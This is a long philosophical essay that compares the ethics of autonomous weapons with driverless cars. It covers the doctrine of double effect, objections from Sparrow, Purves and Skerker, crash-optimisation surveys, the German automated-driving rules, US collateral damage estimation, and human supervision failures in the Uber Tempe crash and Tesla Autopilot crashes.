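An ambulance driver who speeds through a city to save a patient knows that she is slightly more likely to kill a pedestrian. If she does, the death does not help save the patient. A driver who ran someone over to get organs for the patient would be using the death as a means, and the doctrine would forbid this even if the organs saved several people.

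A pilot might bomb a railway bridge to stop an enemy advance, expecting the blast to kill a family who live beside it. The attack would work just as well if the family were away, so their deaths are not his means of stopping the advance. Another pilot might bomb the family's house to frighten railway workers into staying at home. His plan depends on the deaths, so the doctrine of double effect forbids it, even if both attacks kill four people and stop the same trains. The doctrine permits the attack on the bridge only if stopping the advance is important enough to justify the deaths, a condition much like the legal rule of proportionality.

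The doctrine of double effect partly supports the comparison with cars, because it treats both collateral harm and traffic risks as side effects that people may accept for a good enough reason. It doesn't justify killing an enemy fighter, because the attacker means to hit him. That needs a separate justification, such as the threat the fighter poses. Double effect also doesn't excuse hitting someone misidentified as a fighter, because the attacker meant to hit that person. His excuse is that he made an honest mistake, and its strength depends on how much care he took to avoid it.

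The doctrine of double effect is about intentions, so it applies to an autonomous weapon only through the intentions of the person who sends it. An officer who sends one to look for tanks intends to destroy them and foresees that people nearby may die. This analysis works if the weapon is the officer's tool. If the weapon itself decides whom to kill, it is less clear that anyone intended the particular death.

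### The argument from acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, try to explain why so many people dislike weapons that might one day outperform soldiers. One of their two objections is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. The other would apply even to a machine whose decisions were as good as a person's:

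1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. A machine has no such states, so it acts for no reasons at all.
4. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
5. Using one therefore leaves life-and-death decisions to something that can't make them for the right reasons, which is wrong unless something more important outweighs it.

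They illustrate this with a soldier who is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would cause as a reason against it. He joins the army while his country is defending itself against an invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and always obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality. They argue that anyone uneasy about sending this man to war should be equally uneasy about sending a machine. They accept that a few sociopaths get into every army, but think it would be much worse for a government to recruit large numbers of them as a policy.

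The first premise is the most open to doubt. Just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, has long required good intentions from the leaders who start a war. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to every soldier in every attack. They borrow an example about a man who gives Mary flowers. We think him generous if he wants to cheer her up, but spiteful if he only wants to make her boyfriend jealous. Dombrovszki replies that soldiers act under orders, so it may be enough for their commanders to have the right intention. The sociopath's victims also seem to have no complaint that a more sensitive soldier's victims would lack, since both soldiers kill the same people, under the same rules and in the same just cause.

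The argument can even support using machines. If a weapon can't act for the right reasons, it can't act for the wrong ones either, as Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Nobody knows how often soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge, but if most did, replacing them with something that has no motives would be an improvement.

The fourth premise is also disputed. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. On his view, a weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people wrote earlier, so those people are responsible for the deaths. Riesen's essay on the Blog of the APA similarly describes machines that get their goals from people. If this is right, the reasons that matter are human ones, which may be good.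 But as Sparrow observes, supporters of autonomous weapons can't easily call them simple tools while praising them for making complex decisions without human help.

Artillery and remote strikes pass the test because a person chooses the target. An ordinary landmine also passes, because it kills whoever steps on it and doesn't choose anybody. A more advanced mine that could tell soldiers from children would fail, because it would choose its victims without acting for reasons. Purves and colleagues accept this odd result, but reply that their objection is only one consideration and that the advanced mine might still be better overall because it would spare civilians.

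### Whether the argument also forbids driverless cars

A driverless car may also have to make a life-and-death decision. If its brakes fail and it must hit either a cyclist or a group of pedestrians, it will choose between them without acting for any reason. Purves and colleagues saw this problem and gave two answers. The first is that people build cars to travel safely, and lethal choices are not part of a car's normal operation. The second is that a car will rarely face such a choice, while a weapon will make lethal decisions continually.

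Dombrovszki responds to the answer about frequency by arguing that enemy fighters are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count. He says the difference between cars and weapons is then slight, though he admits that weapons are still worse. But this assumes that a machine may kill fighters, which the argument denies. The sociopath's victims are also enemy soldiers. Dombrovszki has a stronger objection when he asks how many lethal decisions a machine may make before it becomes unacceptable. If one such decision is wrong when a weapon makes it, a car that makes one in its lifetime also does something wrong, only less often.

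On the question of purpose, he replies that a state fighting a just war has a right to use weapons, whatever the technology, and that its aim may be to protect civilians and reach peace sooner. Those are good aims, but an army pursues them by killing people, whereas a car can serve its purpose for years without hurting anyone. The doctrine of double effect explains why that difference matters. But it doesn't defend the argument about reasons, because the car with failed brakes still chooses whom to hit without any reasons. The appeal to purpose works only by introducing a different objection, that people should not build machines to kill intentionally.

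Dombrovszki also points out that engineers deliberately leave out a moral sense so that the weapon will follow orders precisely. He calls its likeness to a sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". That explains why an army would want such a machine, but an opponent could object to it for the same reason.

Purves and colleagues do not insist that their two answers work. They are willing to accept that the argument may also rule out driverless cars, because any machine that makes serious moral decisions should have to meet a high standard, and "it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar". This position is consistent, but very few opponents of autonomous weapons would want to give up driverless cars. If human drivers kill many more people by accident than driverless cars do, the rare case in which a car must choose a victim also seems a poor reason to keep humans driving.

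### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow is also one of the two philosophers who argued that human driving should become illegal once self-driving cars are safer, but he supports a treaty against autonomous weapons. In *Robots and respect* he accepts that such weapons might identify targets more reliably than people in some settings, such as submarine warfare, so his main objection is not about error rates.

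Sparrow starts from a 1972 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be directed at him as a person, and not merely at the situation he is part of. A soldier who fires at an enemy because that man is fighting can meet this condition. The soldier also recognises that the man would have had a right to be spared if he had been a civilian. Sparrow argues that when a machine picks the target, in a sense no one decides whether that person should live or die.

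This objection is strong only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, what matters is the relationship between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer may not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow concludes that if commanders can respect the people they kill with missiles and mines, they can do the same with a robot. He adds that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines and long-range missiles.

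Sparrow therefore offers a second version of the argument, based on what an attack expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and a survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. Sparrow takes this as evidence that people think being killed by a robot means being treated "like vermin". This version would not rule out artillery, and it would rule out mines or remote strikes only if people came to see them the same way. It does not apply to driverless cars, because nobody sends them out to kill.

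Anderson and Waxman, however, expect people who grow up trusting self-driving cars to demand similar technology in war. If they are right, the public hostility to autonomous weapons that Sparrow relies on may fade, which would weaken his case for a treaty. Sparrow could answer that conventions can also turn against a weapon, as they did with chemical weapons, which armies once regarded as legitimate.

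Jenkins and Purves reply to Sparrow in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They also argue that sending machines is consistent with respect in any situation where an army is permitted to send soldiers and machines would cause fewer civilian casualties. In a later paper with Skerker, they add that weapons such as poison gas and napalm are evil because they cause needless suffering, which robots don't have to cause. But Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), questions whether suffering can distinguish evil weapons from accepted ones, because accepted weapons also cause a great deal of it.

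The philosopher Peter Asaro made a similar objection in 2012, based on human judgement. He argued that certain laws can't be automated because legislators wrote them for people to interpret. Due process, for example, gives a person the right to question a rule and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding", as Skerker and colleagues quote him. But a soldier under artillery fire can't appeal to anyone either. If Asaro requires that targets have a chance to be heard, his objection rules out most of modern war. He may require only that a person make an informed decision before each attack, which artillery and remote strikes can satisfy but mines can't.

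A human decision at least leaves room for mercy. Scharre's sniper team in Afghanistan let the girl with the goats live, although the law may have allowed them to shoot her. An error rate would not distinguish those soldiers from a machine that shot her lawfully. But a gun crew firing at a target 20 kilometres away has very little chance to show such mercy, so the room for mercy is an advantage of soldiers who can see their targets rather than of human control in general.

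### What soldiers agree to

Skerker and colleagues think that none of these arguments quite explains why an enemy soldier could object to being a robot's target. Their own explanation rests on the moral equality of combatants, the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to attack each other, whichever side is in the right. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including the foreign armies that protect other people.
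2. A soldier therefore gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and they give up the same right in return.
3. A person can give up such a right only to someone who can have duties, which requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
4. A machine doesn't understand this, because it has no life of its own to lose and no projects that matter to it.
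5. A soldier can't pass his permission to kill on to a machine.
6. Everyone an autonomous weapon attacks is therefore an illegitimate target, and the officer who sent it has wronged them.

They support the fifth step by comparing the soldier to an accountant. A client who lets her accountant see her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm. They think it would be equally wrong to send trained dogs or children to kill enemy soldiers, because neither can bear the duties that go with the permission.

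Skerker and colleagues make the clearest attempt to separate autonomous weapons from other ways of killing at a distance. An officer on a submarine who launches a missile never sees the people he kills, but he selects the target and can think about what he is doing. A rifle or an artillery shell doesn't select anyone. Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple autonomous weapon is only a tool, so their objection applies only to sophisticated ones. The awkward result is that an army that replaced a sophisticated weapon with a cruder one would escape the objection, even if the cruder weapon killed more civilians.

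The argument also depends on the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill, which many philosophers deny when one side is the aggressor. Skerker and colleagues don't try to convince these critics, and say that their aim is to explain why people find the weapons repugnant. They also leave aside conscripts, who did not choose to become soldiers and would need a more complicated argument. One of the three co-authors doesn't share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

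They extend the argument to civilians, which creates a problem with cars. On their account, civilians give up part of their right not to be endangered because they want their own army to be able to fight, which sometimes means risking the lives of civilians on the other side. But civilians give up this part of their right only to people who can understand what a life is worth. A machine that kills three civilians as collateral harm therefore wrongs them, even if a human officer would have approved the same attack and the same deaths.

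A driverless taxi doesn't understand what a life is worth either. If pedestrians can accept danger only from beings that do, they can't accept it from the taxi, however safe it is. Skerker and colleagues could reply that the taxi company endangers the pedestrians and the car is only its tool, but an army could say the same about collateral harm from its weapons. Skerker and colleagues could avoid this problem by limiting their objection to people whom a machine selects as targets. The objection would then not apply to driverless cars, but it would no longer apply to collateral harm either.

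### What a civilian would choose

These objections are hardest to defend to the people whom the weapons might save. In a hypothetical attack on a town of 20,000 civilians, each civilian has a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying if the army sends soldiers and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it sends autonomous weapons, so about 20 people would die instead of 40. Nobody knows in advance who would die, so every civilian has the same reason to prefer the weapons. Someone who insists on soldiers out of respect for human life would have to tell each civilian to accept twice the risk of death so that any killing is done by a person.

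Sparrow considers a real case of this kind. The historian Brian Williams argues that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Sparrow replies that such a preference is not real consent. The attacker is in effect asking people who may have done nothing to cause the war to let one weapon endanger them because the attacker will otherwise use something worse.

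He is right that their choice can't justify the attack. But their choice can still matter to how the army carries out an attack that will happen anyway. If a criminal poisons someone and a doctor offers the victim two treatments, the victim is choosing under duress. That choice doesn't excuse the criminal, but the doctor should respect it.

Sparrow also thinks that doing better than human soldiers is the wrong standard for a machine. A soldier who wrongly killed two civilians for every ten fighters could not defend himself by saying that others killed three. Any soldier could refrain from deliberately or negligently attacking civilians, so it is reasonable to demand that all of them do. An army can't demand this of a machine that it deploys knowing the machine will sometimes break the rules. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues instead that a machine only has to perform better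 than the average soldier.

It is fair to demand perfection of each soldier, but that demand is less useful to a general deciding whether to send soldiers or autonomous weapons. She knows that some of her 1,000 soldiers will also attack civilians, even if she can't say which ones, so she has to choose between two expected numbers of victims. Sparrow, writing with Howard, accepted that governments should judge driverless cars by total deaths. He can reject that standard for weapons if deliberate killing is a different kind of act, but many of the civilian deaths in question are mistakes or side effects.

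Unlike the woman in the town, enemy soldiers may be more likely to die if the weapon is effective, so they have no similar reason to choose it. They would benefit if it were better at recognising surrender, but Sparrow considers this one of the hardest tasks for a machine. The objections about reasons, respect and permission are therefore most persuasive when applied to the fighters whom the weapon kills on purpose, and least persuasive as grounds for refusing civilians a safer weapon.

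### How many lives would outweigh the objection

None of these philosophers gives a number. Purves and colleagues say their objection could be outweighed if the weapons were significantly better than soldiers, for example by making fewer mistakes. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether their objection should outweigh the lives the weapons might save. Sparrow says the case for the weapons depends partly on how much weight people give to results.

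In the invented battle for a town, using machines on the cautious setting instead of infantry saved 10 civilians and 55 of the army's own soldiers. The machines killed 200 enemy fighters. Someone might argue that each of those 200 killings involved an extra wrong because a machine chose the victim. If each wrong were 5 per cent as bad as a death, together they would cancel the benefit of saving the 10 civilians. To cancel the benefit of saving all 65 people, each would have to be about a third as bad as a death.

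Many philosophers would refuse to make this calculation, because they think some ways of treating people are wrong however many deaths they would prevent. A common compromise is to prohibit such treatment unless it would prevent a disaster. But a defender of that position still has to decide how many deaths count as a disaster, whether 65 or 65,000. An absolute prohibition avoids the question, but it requires accepting any number of avoidable deaths.

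The number matters much less for the weapon Riesen is willing to defend, which only has to perform as well as people. A weapon that does no better than that saves no civilians, and it saves no soldiers either where a remotely piloted machine could do the same job. Even a weak objection to letting a machine choose its victims would then be enough to rule the weapon out, because giving it up would lead to no extra deaths.

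## Decisions about lives written in advance

If Robillard is right that an autonomous weapon only carries out conditional orders, the people who wrote those orders made the moral choice. Engineers write conditional orders for driverless cars too, and some of those orders may determine who gets hurt in a crash. The two technologies look most alike in that people decide beforehand whom the machine will put at risk.

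### Choosing what to hit

In 2014 Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, wrote in *Wired* that programming a car to hit one kind of object instead of another "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm". Steadman (2014) quoted him in *This week the UN is going to debate the ethics of killer* the day before UN experts met to discuss autonomous weapons.

Lin (2014), in *What Google Cars Can Learn From Killer Robots*, uses "crash-optimization" to mean choosing what a car hits when it can't avoid a crash. Suppose the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet. Software that minimised injuries would steer towards the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. For the same reason, it might steer towards a Volvo, an example that appears in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*. The rule reduces expected harm but puts careful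 people at greater risk.

In Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, Lin contrasts a driver's bad reflex with a car deliberately programmed to put certain people at greater risk. A programmer can't plead panic, as a driver with no time to think could, because the programmer has had months to decide.

Planners already decide on many air strikes hours or days ahead, so writing the decision into software changes less about a strike than about a crash. Lin's comparison is also inexact because a targeting algorithm selects things to destroy, whereas a car's programmers want it to hit nothing. Their rule for crashes is closer to the way military planners limit harm to bystanders. For example, an officer may change a bomb's direction of approach so that fewer fragments fly towards a school and more towards a warehouse.

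### What people want a car to do

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23 per cent when it would save a single pedestrian.

Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. Respondents in a third survey imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each type, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. A law requiring the self-sacrificing type was no more popular, and the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it.

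Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose, for illustration, that self-sacrifice would save five people a year and that driverless cars would save 1,000 overall. If the law reduced the use of the cars by 1 per cent, about ten more people would die each year, twice as many as self-sacrifice would save. But the respondents received 25 cents to imagine a car that none of them could yet buy, so their answers may not predict what they would do. Their reluctance may also matter less for taxis, because passengers don't choose the software, though they can choose a rival company.

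In the Moral Machine, an online game, players decided whether a driverless car should swerve when either choice would kill one group or another. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally, among other things. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

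The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in one that included Latin America. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A single worldwide rule would therefore offend many people in some countries. The players were volunteers, so they weren't a representative sample of their countries, and the game told them exactly who would die. A real car could only estimate the likely outcomes, and it couldn't reliably distinguish an executive from a homeless person.

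### The German rule against weighing people

A German government commission had already rejected some of these preferences. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), led by a former constitutional judge, issued 20 rules. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition when a crash is unavoidable. Awad and colleagues don't think governments must follow public opinion, but they warn of a strong backlash when a car that obeys this rule kills a child.

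Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet it adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission resolves this apparent conflict by considering when the decision is made. Before anyone knows who will be in a crash, a rule that lowers everybody's risk equally is in everybody's interest, including the person it later harms. The commission compares this with vaccination, which protects the population although it may harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Once particular people are in danger, the car may not sacrifice one to save others. The commission could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

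A rule that steered cars towards motorcyclists with helmets would fail the commission's test because it would not lower everyone's risk equally. It might still pass Simpson and Müller's test for weapons, which allows unequal reductions in risk, if those motorcyclists were safer than they are among human drivers.

The commission drew on a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere instruments. Under the law of war, the rule of proportionality can allow an army to kill innocent bystanders, so the commission's standard for cars is stricter than the legal standard for bombs.

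### Small risks instead of dilemmas

Engineers often reply that a well-designed car will almost never have to choose a victim, because it will slow down before the choice arises. The commission's Rule 5 takes this approach and calls for defensive driving, better brakes and limits on where the cars operate.

Developers of driverless taxis now work in much the same way. Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes measured whether its software avoided the crash, not whom the car would hit. Carmakers also have little reason to announce a rule for choosing victims. In 2016 the press quoted a Mercedes-Benz executive saying the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The company backed down after an angry reaction, according to Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018).

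Lin's answer, as Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) summarises it, is that such a rule raises an ethical question however rarely a car applies it. That is true, but a rule that almost never applies can't make much difference to the number of deaths. A more serious difficulty is that a car also distributes risk when it drives normally. Planning software typically compares several paths many times a second, scoring each for danger, comfort and delay. In this invented case, a car comes up behind a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane:

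| What the car does | Cyclists killed per billion encounters | Passengers killed per billion encounters | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close to the cyclist | 6 | 1 | 7 | None |
| Passes midway between them | 3 | 3 | 6 | None |
| Passes close to the lorry | 1 | 7 | 8 | None |
| Waits for the lorry to go by | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 seconds |

If the car can't wait and every death counts equally, it should pass midway. If its maker counts passengers' deaths double, passing close to the cyclist scores 8 and passing midway scores 9. The car will choose the lower score and pass close to the cyclist, and three more cyclists will die for every two passengers saved. Nobody watching a single car would notice that its maker had made a choice about lives.

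Waiting is safest under both weightings, so a cautious company will choose it. But somebody has to decide how long a car may hold up traffic, because a car that stopped for every conceivable danger would never arrive. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accepts that legislators will have to balance the number of accident victims against the flow of traffic.

### How the American military estimates civilian harm

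Armies have a formal procedure for predicting how many bystanders an attack will hurt, called collateral damage estimation. Two public documents describe the American version: the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a classified edition has since replaced. The procedure has five main parts:

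1. **Target.** Officers must be reasonably certain that the object is a legitimate military target, and their rules of engagement must allow the attack. Otherwise the process stops.
2. **Weapon effect.** Analysts draw a line around the target at a distance that covers the effects of almost any conventional American weapon. If they find no homes, schools or other civilian objects inside it, they normally rate the risk as low and need go no further.
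3. **Mitigation.** If they do find some, they redraw the area for a particular weapon, then for a particular fuse and, if necessary, a direction of approach. A delayed fuse, for example, can let a bomb bury itself before it explodes, so that fewer fragments fly out.
4. **People.** If civilian objects remain inside the area, analysts multiply the affected floor or ground area by the expected density of people and by a casualty factor, the share of those people whom the weapon would kill or injure. They use different densities for day and night.
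5. **Approval.** A commander decides whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether a more senior person must decide. Targets with a high casualty estimate normally need the approval of the President or the Secretary of Defense.

In an invented example, a command post stands beside a restaurant. A large bomb would endanger 200 square metres of the restaurant, where there are 40 people during the day. With a casualty factor of 0.25, one of the values in the Joint Staff briefing, the estimate is ten people killed or injured. A smaller bomb that endangers only 50 square metres lowers the estimate to 2.5. At night, when only four people are in the larger area, the estimate for the large bomb is one.

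These figures are less exact than they look. The briefing calls casualty estimation "not an exact science", and the method leaves out malfunctioning weapons and passers-by nobody knew about. When time is short, a pilot or an observer on the ground may make a rough estimate aloud, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a degraded method that creates more risk. The process may also systematically underestimate casualties, and Defense Daily quotes a proposal to recalibrate it if it does.

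The calculation also doesn't help if the target is wrong. The 2015 instruction notes that most of what it calls collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, while CNA found that half did in Afghanistan. If the command post is really a clinic, an estimate of one casualty next door leaves out everyone in the clinic.

Germany does not allow self-driving cars to sort people by age, but American military planners sort buildings on a no-strike list, with schools, hospitals and places of worship in the first category and homes, hotels and markets in the second. Analysts are instructed to pay special attention to the first category, so a child may get more protection in a classroom than at home.

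### Cut-off values for civilian deaths

Commanders have sometimes used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian casualties above which an officer must refer a strike to someone more senior for approval. Defense Daily reported that American forces used such values against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, that the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018, and that it later described their removal as one of the lessons of that campaign.

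During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any air strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them, according to a *New York Times* report that July. In December 2024 the *Times* reported that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike in Gaza.

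A cut-off value determines who decides on an attack, but it can't show that the attack is proportionate. If the value is ten, a junior officer can approve a strike that would kill nine civilians to destroy one lorry, although that harm may well be excessive. A strike that would kill 12 civilians and end a siege must go to a general, who may lawfully approve it. Officers may also come to treat the number as an allowance. A hundred strikes that each killed nine civilians would kill 900 without a senior commander having considered any of the strikes.

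This weakens comparisons based on error rates. A weapon with a limit of 20 could kill 20 bystanders in every attack while operating within its instructions, and none of those deaths would count as errors. A car's crash record, by contrast, includes the people it kills even when the software works as intended.

### What each rule has to weigh

The car behind the cyclist has an option that takes five seconds longer but is otherwise better for everyone. Not attacking the command post would harm the fewest civilians, but the law of war doesn't require an army to make that choice. Waiting until night cuts the estimated civilian casualties from ten to one, but the enemy officers may have left by then. The commander must decide how many civilian casualties killing the officers would justify.

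Road planners also accept some deaths in exchange for other benefits, but they can measure both in money. Transport departments put a value on preventing a death and on saving an hour of travel, and use both values to decide whether a new junction is worth building. People dispute these values, but officials can publish them and apply them consistently.

Military advantage has no agreed unit. An army could count the soldiers an attack would save, but the attack may gain a hill, a day's delay or surprise instead, and experienced commanders will disagree about what these are worth. Even a count of soldiers saved wouldn't settle how many foreign civilians an army may endanger to protect one of its own soldiers, and the doctrine of double effect doesn't specify a ratio.

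### Whether proportionality can be fixed in advance

Some of the work is already mechanical. In 2009 the American training course included four hours on a software "wizard" for collateral damage estimation. A weapon could in principle make its own estimate and hold fire above a set limit. The best case for letting it do so runs as follows:

1. Before the attack, a commander judges the least military advantage that destroying the target would bring at any time in the next hour.
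2. She sets a limit on civilian casualties that would not be excessive even for that advantage.
3. The weapon attacks only if its estimate is within the limit, and breaks off when the hour ends.
4. If her judgement and the weapon's estimate are both correct, any attack it makes is proportionate.

On this account the machine never weighs lives against advantage, because the commander has already done so. She can consult lawyers and isn't under fire, so her decision may be better than a pilot's hurried estimate. Her position is like that of the car programmers Anderson and Waxman describe.

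The German commission's Rule 8 supports the opposite answer, although it concerns cars. According to the rule, a genuine choice between lives depends on the actual situation, including how the people involved unpredictably behave, so nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable, and a court can judge culpability only afterwards, when it knows the circumstances. Circumstances in war change at least as fast. A bridge that is vital at noon may be worthless an hour later because the enemy has crossed it or offered to surrender.

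Military doctrine also leaves the last step to a person. The American procedure ends with a question for the commander, and the French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the commander can take the first step, which requires her to know how important the target will be throughout the hour. She probably can if the target is a rocket battery that is shelling a town. The main drawback of a low limit is then that it rules out some lawful attacks. She can't if the weapon will search a wide area for several days, because it may find targets whose importance nobody has assessed. A limit low enough for the least important of them would stop the weapon from attacking most of the others when they are in a town.

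The third step is uncertain even for the rocket battery. The weapon must estimate how many civilians are nearby, and its sensors can't count people sheltering in a cellar. The commander could assume every cellar is full, but then the weapon would never fire in many towns.

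## When a person supervises the machine

A weapon's sensors can't count the people in a cellar, but a person watching the weapon might know that families shelter there and call off the attack. According to Premise 6, such supervision cannot secure the safety gain that machines offer. If it can, an army doesn't have to choose between saving lives and keeping a person in control.

### What a supervisor has to achieve

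A supervisor makes a machine safer when she catches its mistakes, and more dangerous when she overrules it wrongly. Suppose the machine errs in a fraction e of cases, she catches a fraction c of those errors, and she turns a fraction w of its correct decisions into harmful ones. Together they go wrong in this share of cases:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The machine alone goes wrong in a share e, so supervision reduces harm only if

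w < ec/(1 − e)

If the machine errs 1 time in 100 and its supervisor catches half of the errors, she can spoil almost 1 correct decision in 200 before she does more harm than good. If engineers improve the machine until it errs 1 time in 10,000, and she becomes so bored that she catches only a tenth of the errors, she does more good than harm only if she spoils fewer than 1 correct decision in 100,000.

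### Why people supervise badly

There is good evidence that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer, because they watch a reliable system less closely. Psychologists call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

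Over-trust is a related problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A person may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or may follow an instruction that is wrong. This can happen even to people who know the system well. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, drove past his motorway exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

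A supervisor who notices a problem may still have too little time to understand it, as Sparrow and Howard warned. Someone who has been steering all along already knows most of what she needs to understand the problem.

Supervisors' skills also fade. In 2009 ice on an Air France jet caused inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and a flurry of warnings made it very hard for them to see what was wrong before it crashed. Kahn and colleagues report the concern that Airbus's automation had made pilots too dependent on it, though they also say automation has made flying safer overall. Trained professionals probably supervise better than ordinary drivers, but the crash shows that training doesn't remove the problem.

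### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, and Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and intervene. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
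|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
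| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held off braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

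An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond, which the investigators thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times before with the software driving.

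The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. An ordinary Volvo, with a person driving and automatic braking as the backup,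 might therefore have been safer than Uber's self-driving car, which relied on a person who, unlike software, could get bored waiting for a rare emergency.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber's operator was a paid employee with three weeks of training. Tesla owners supervise Autopilot, a Level 2 system, with no special training. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside about four in ten because another driver was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

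For 109 of those frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was ten seconds or more. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's checks for attentiveness.

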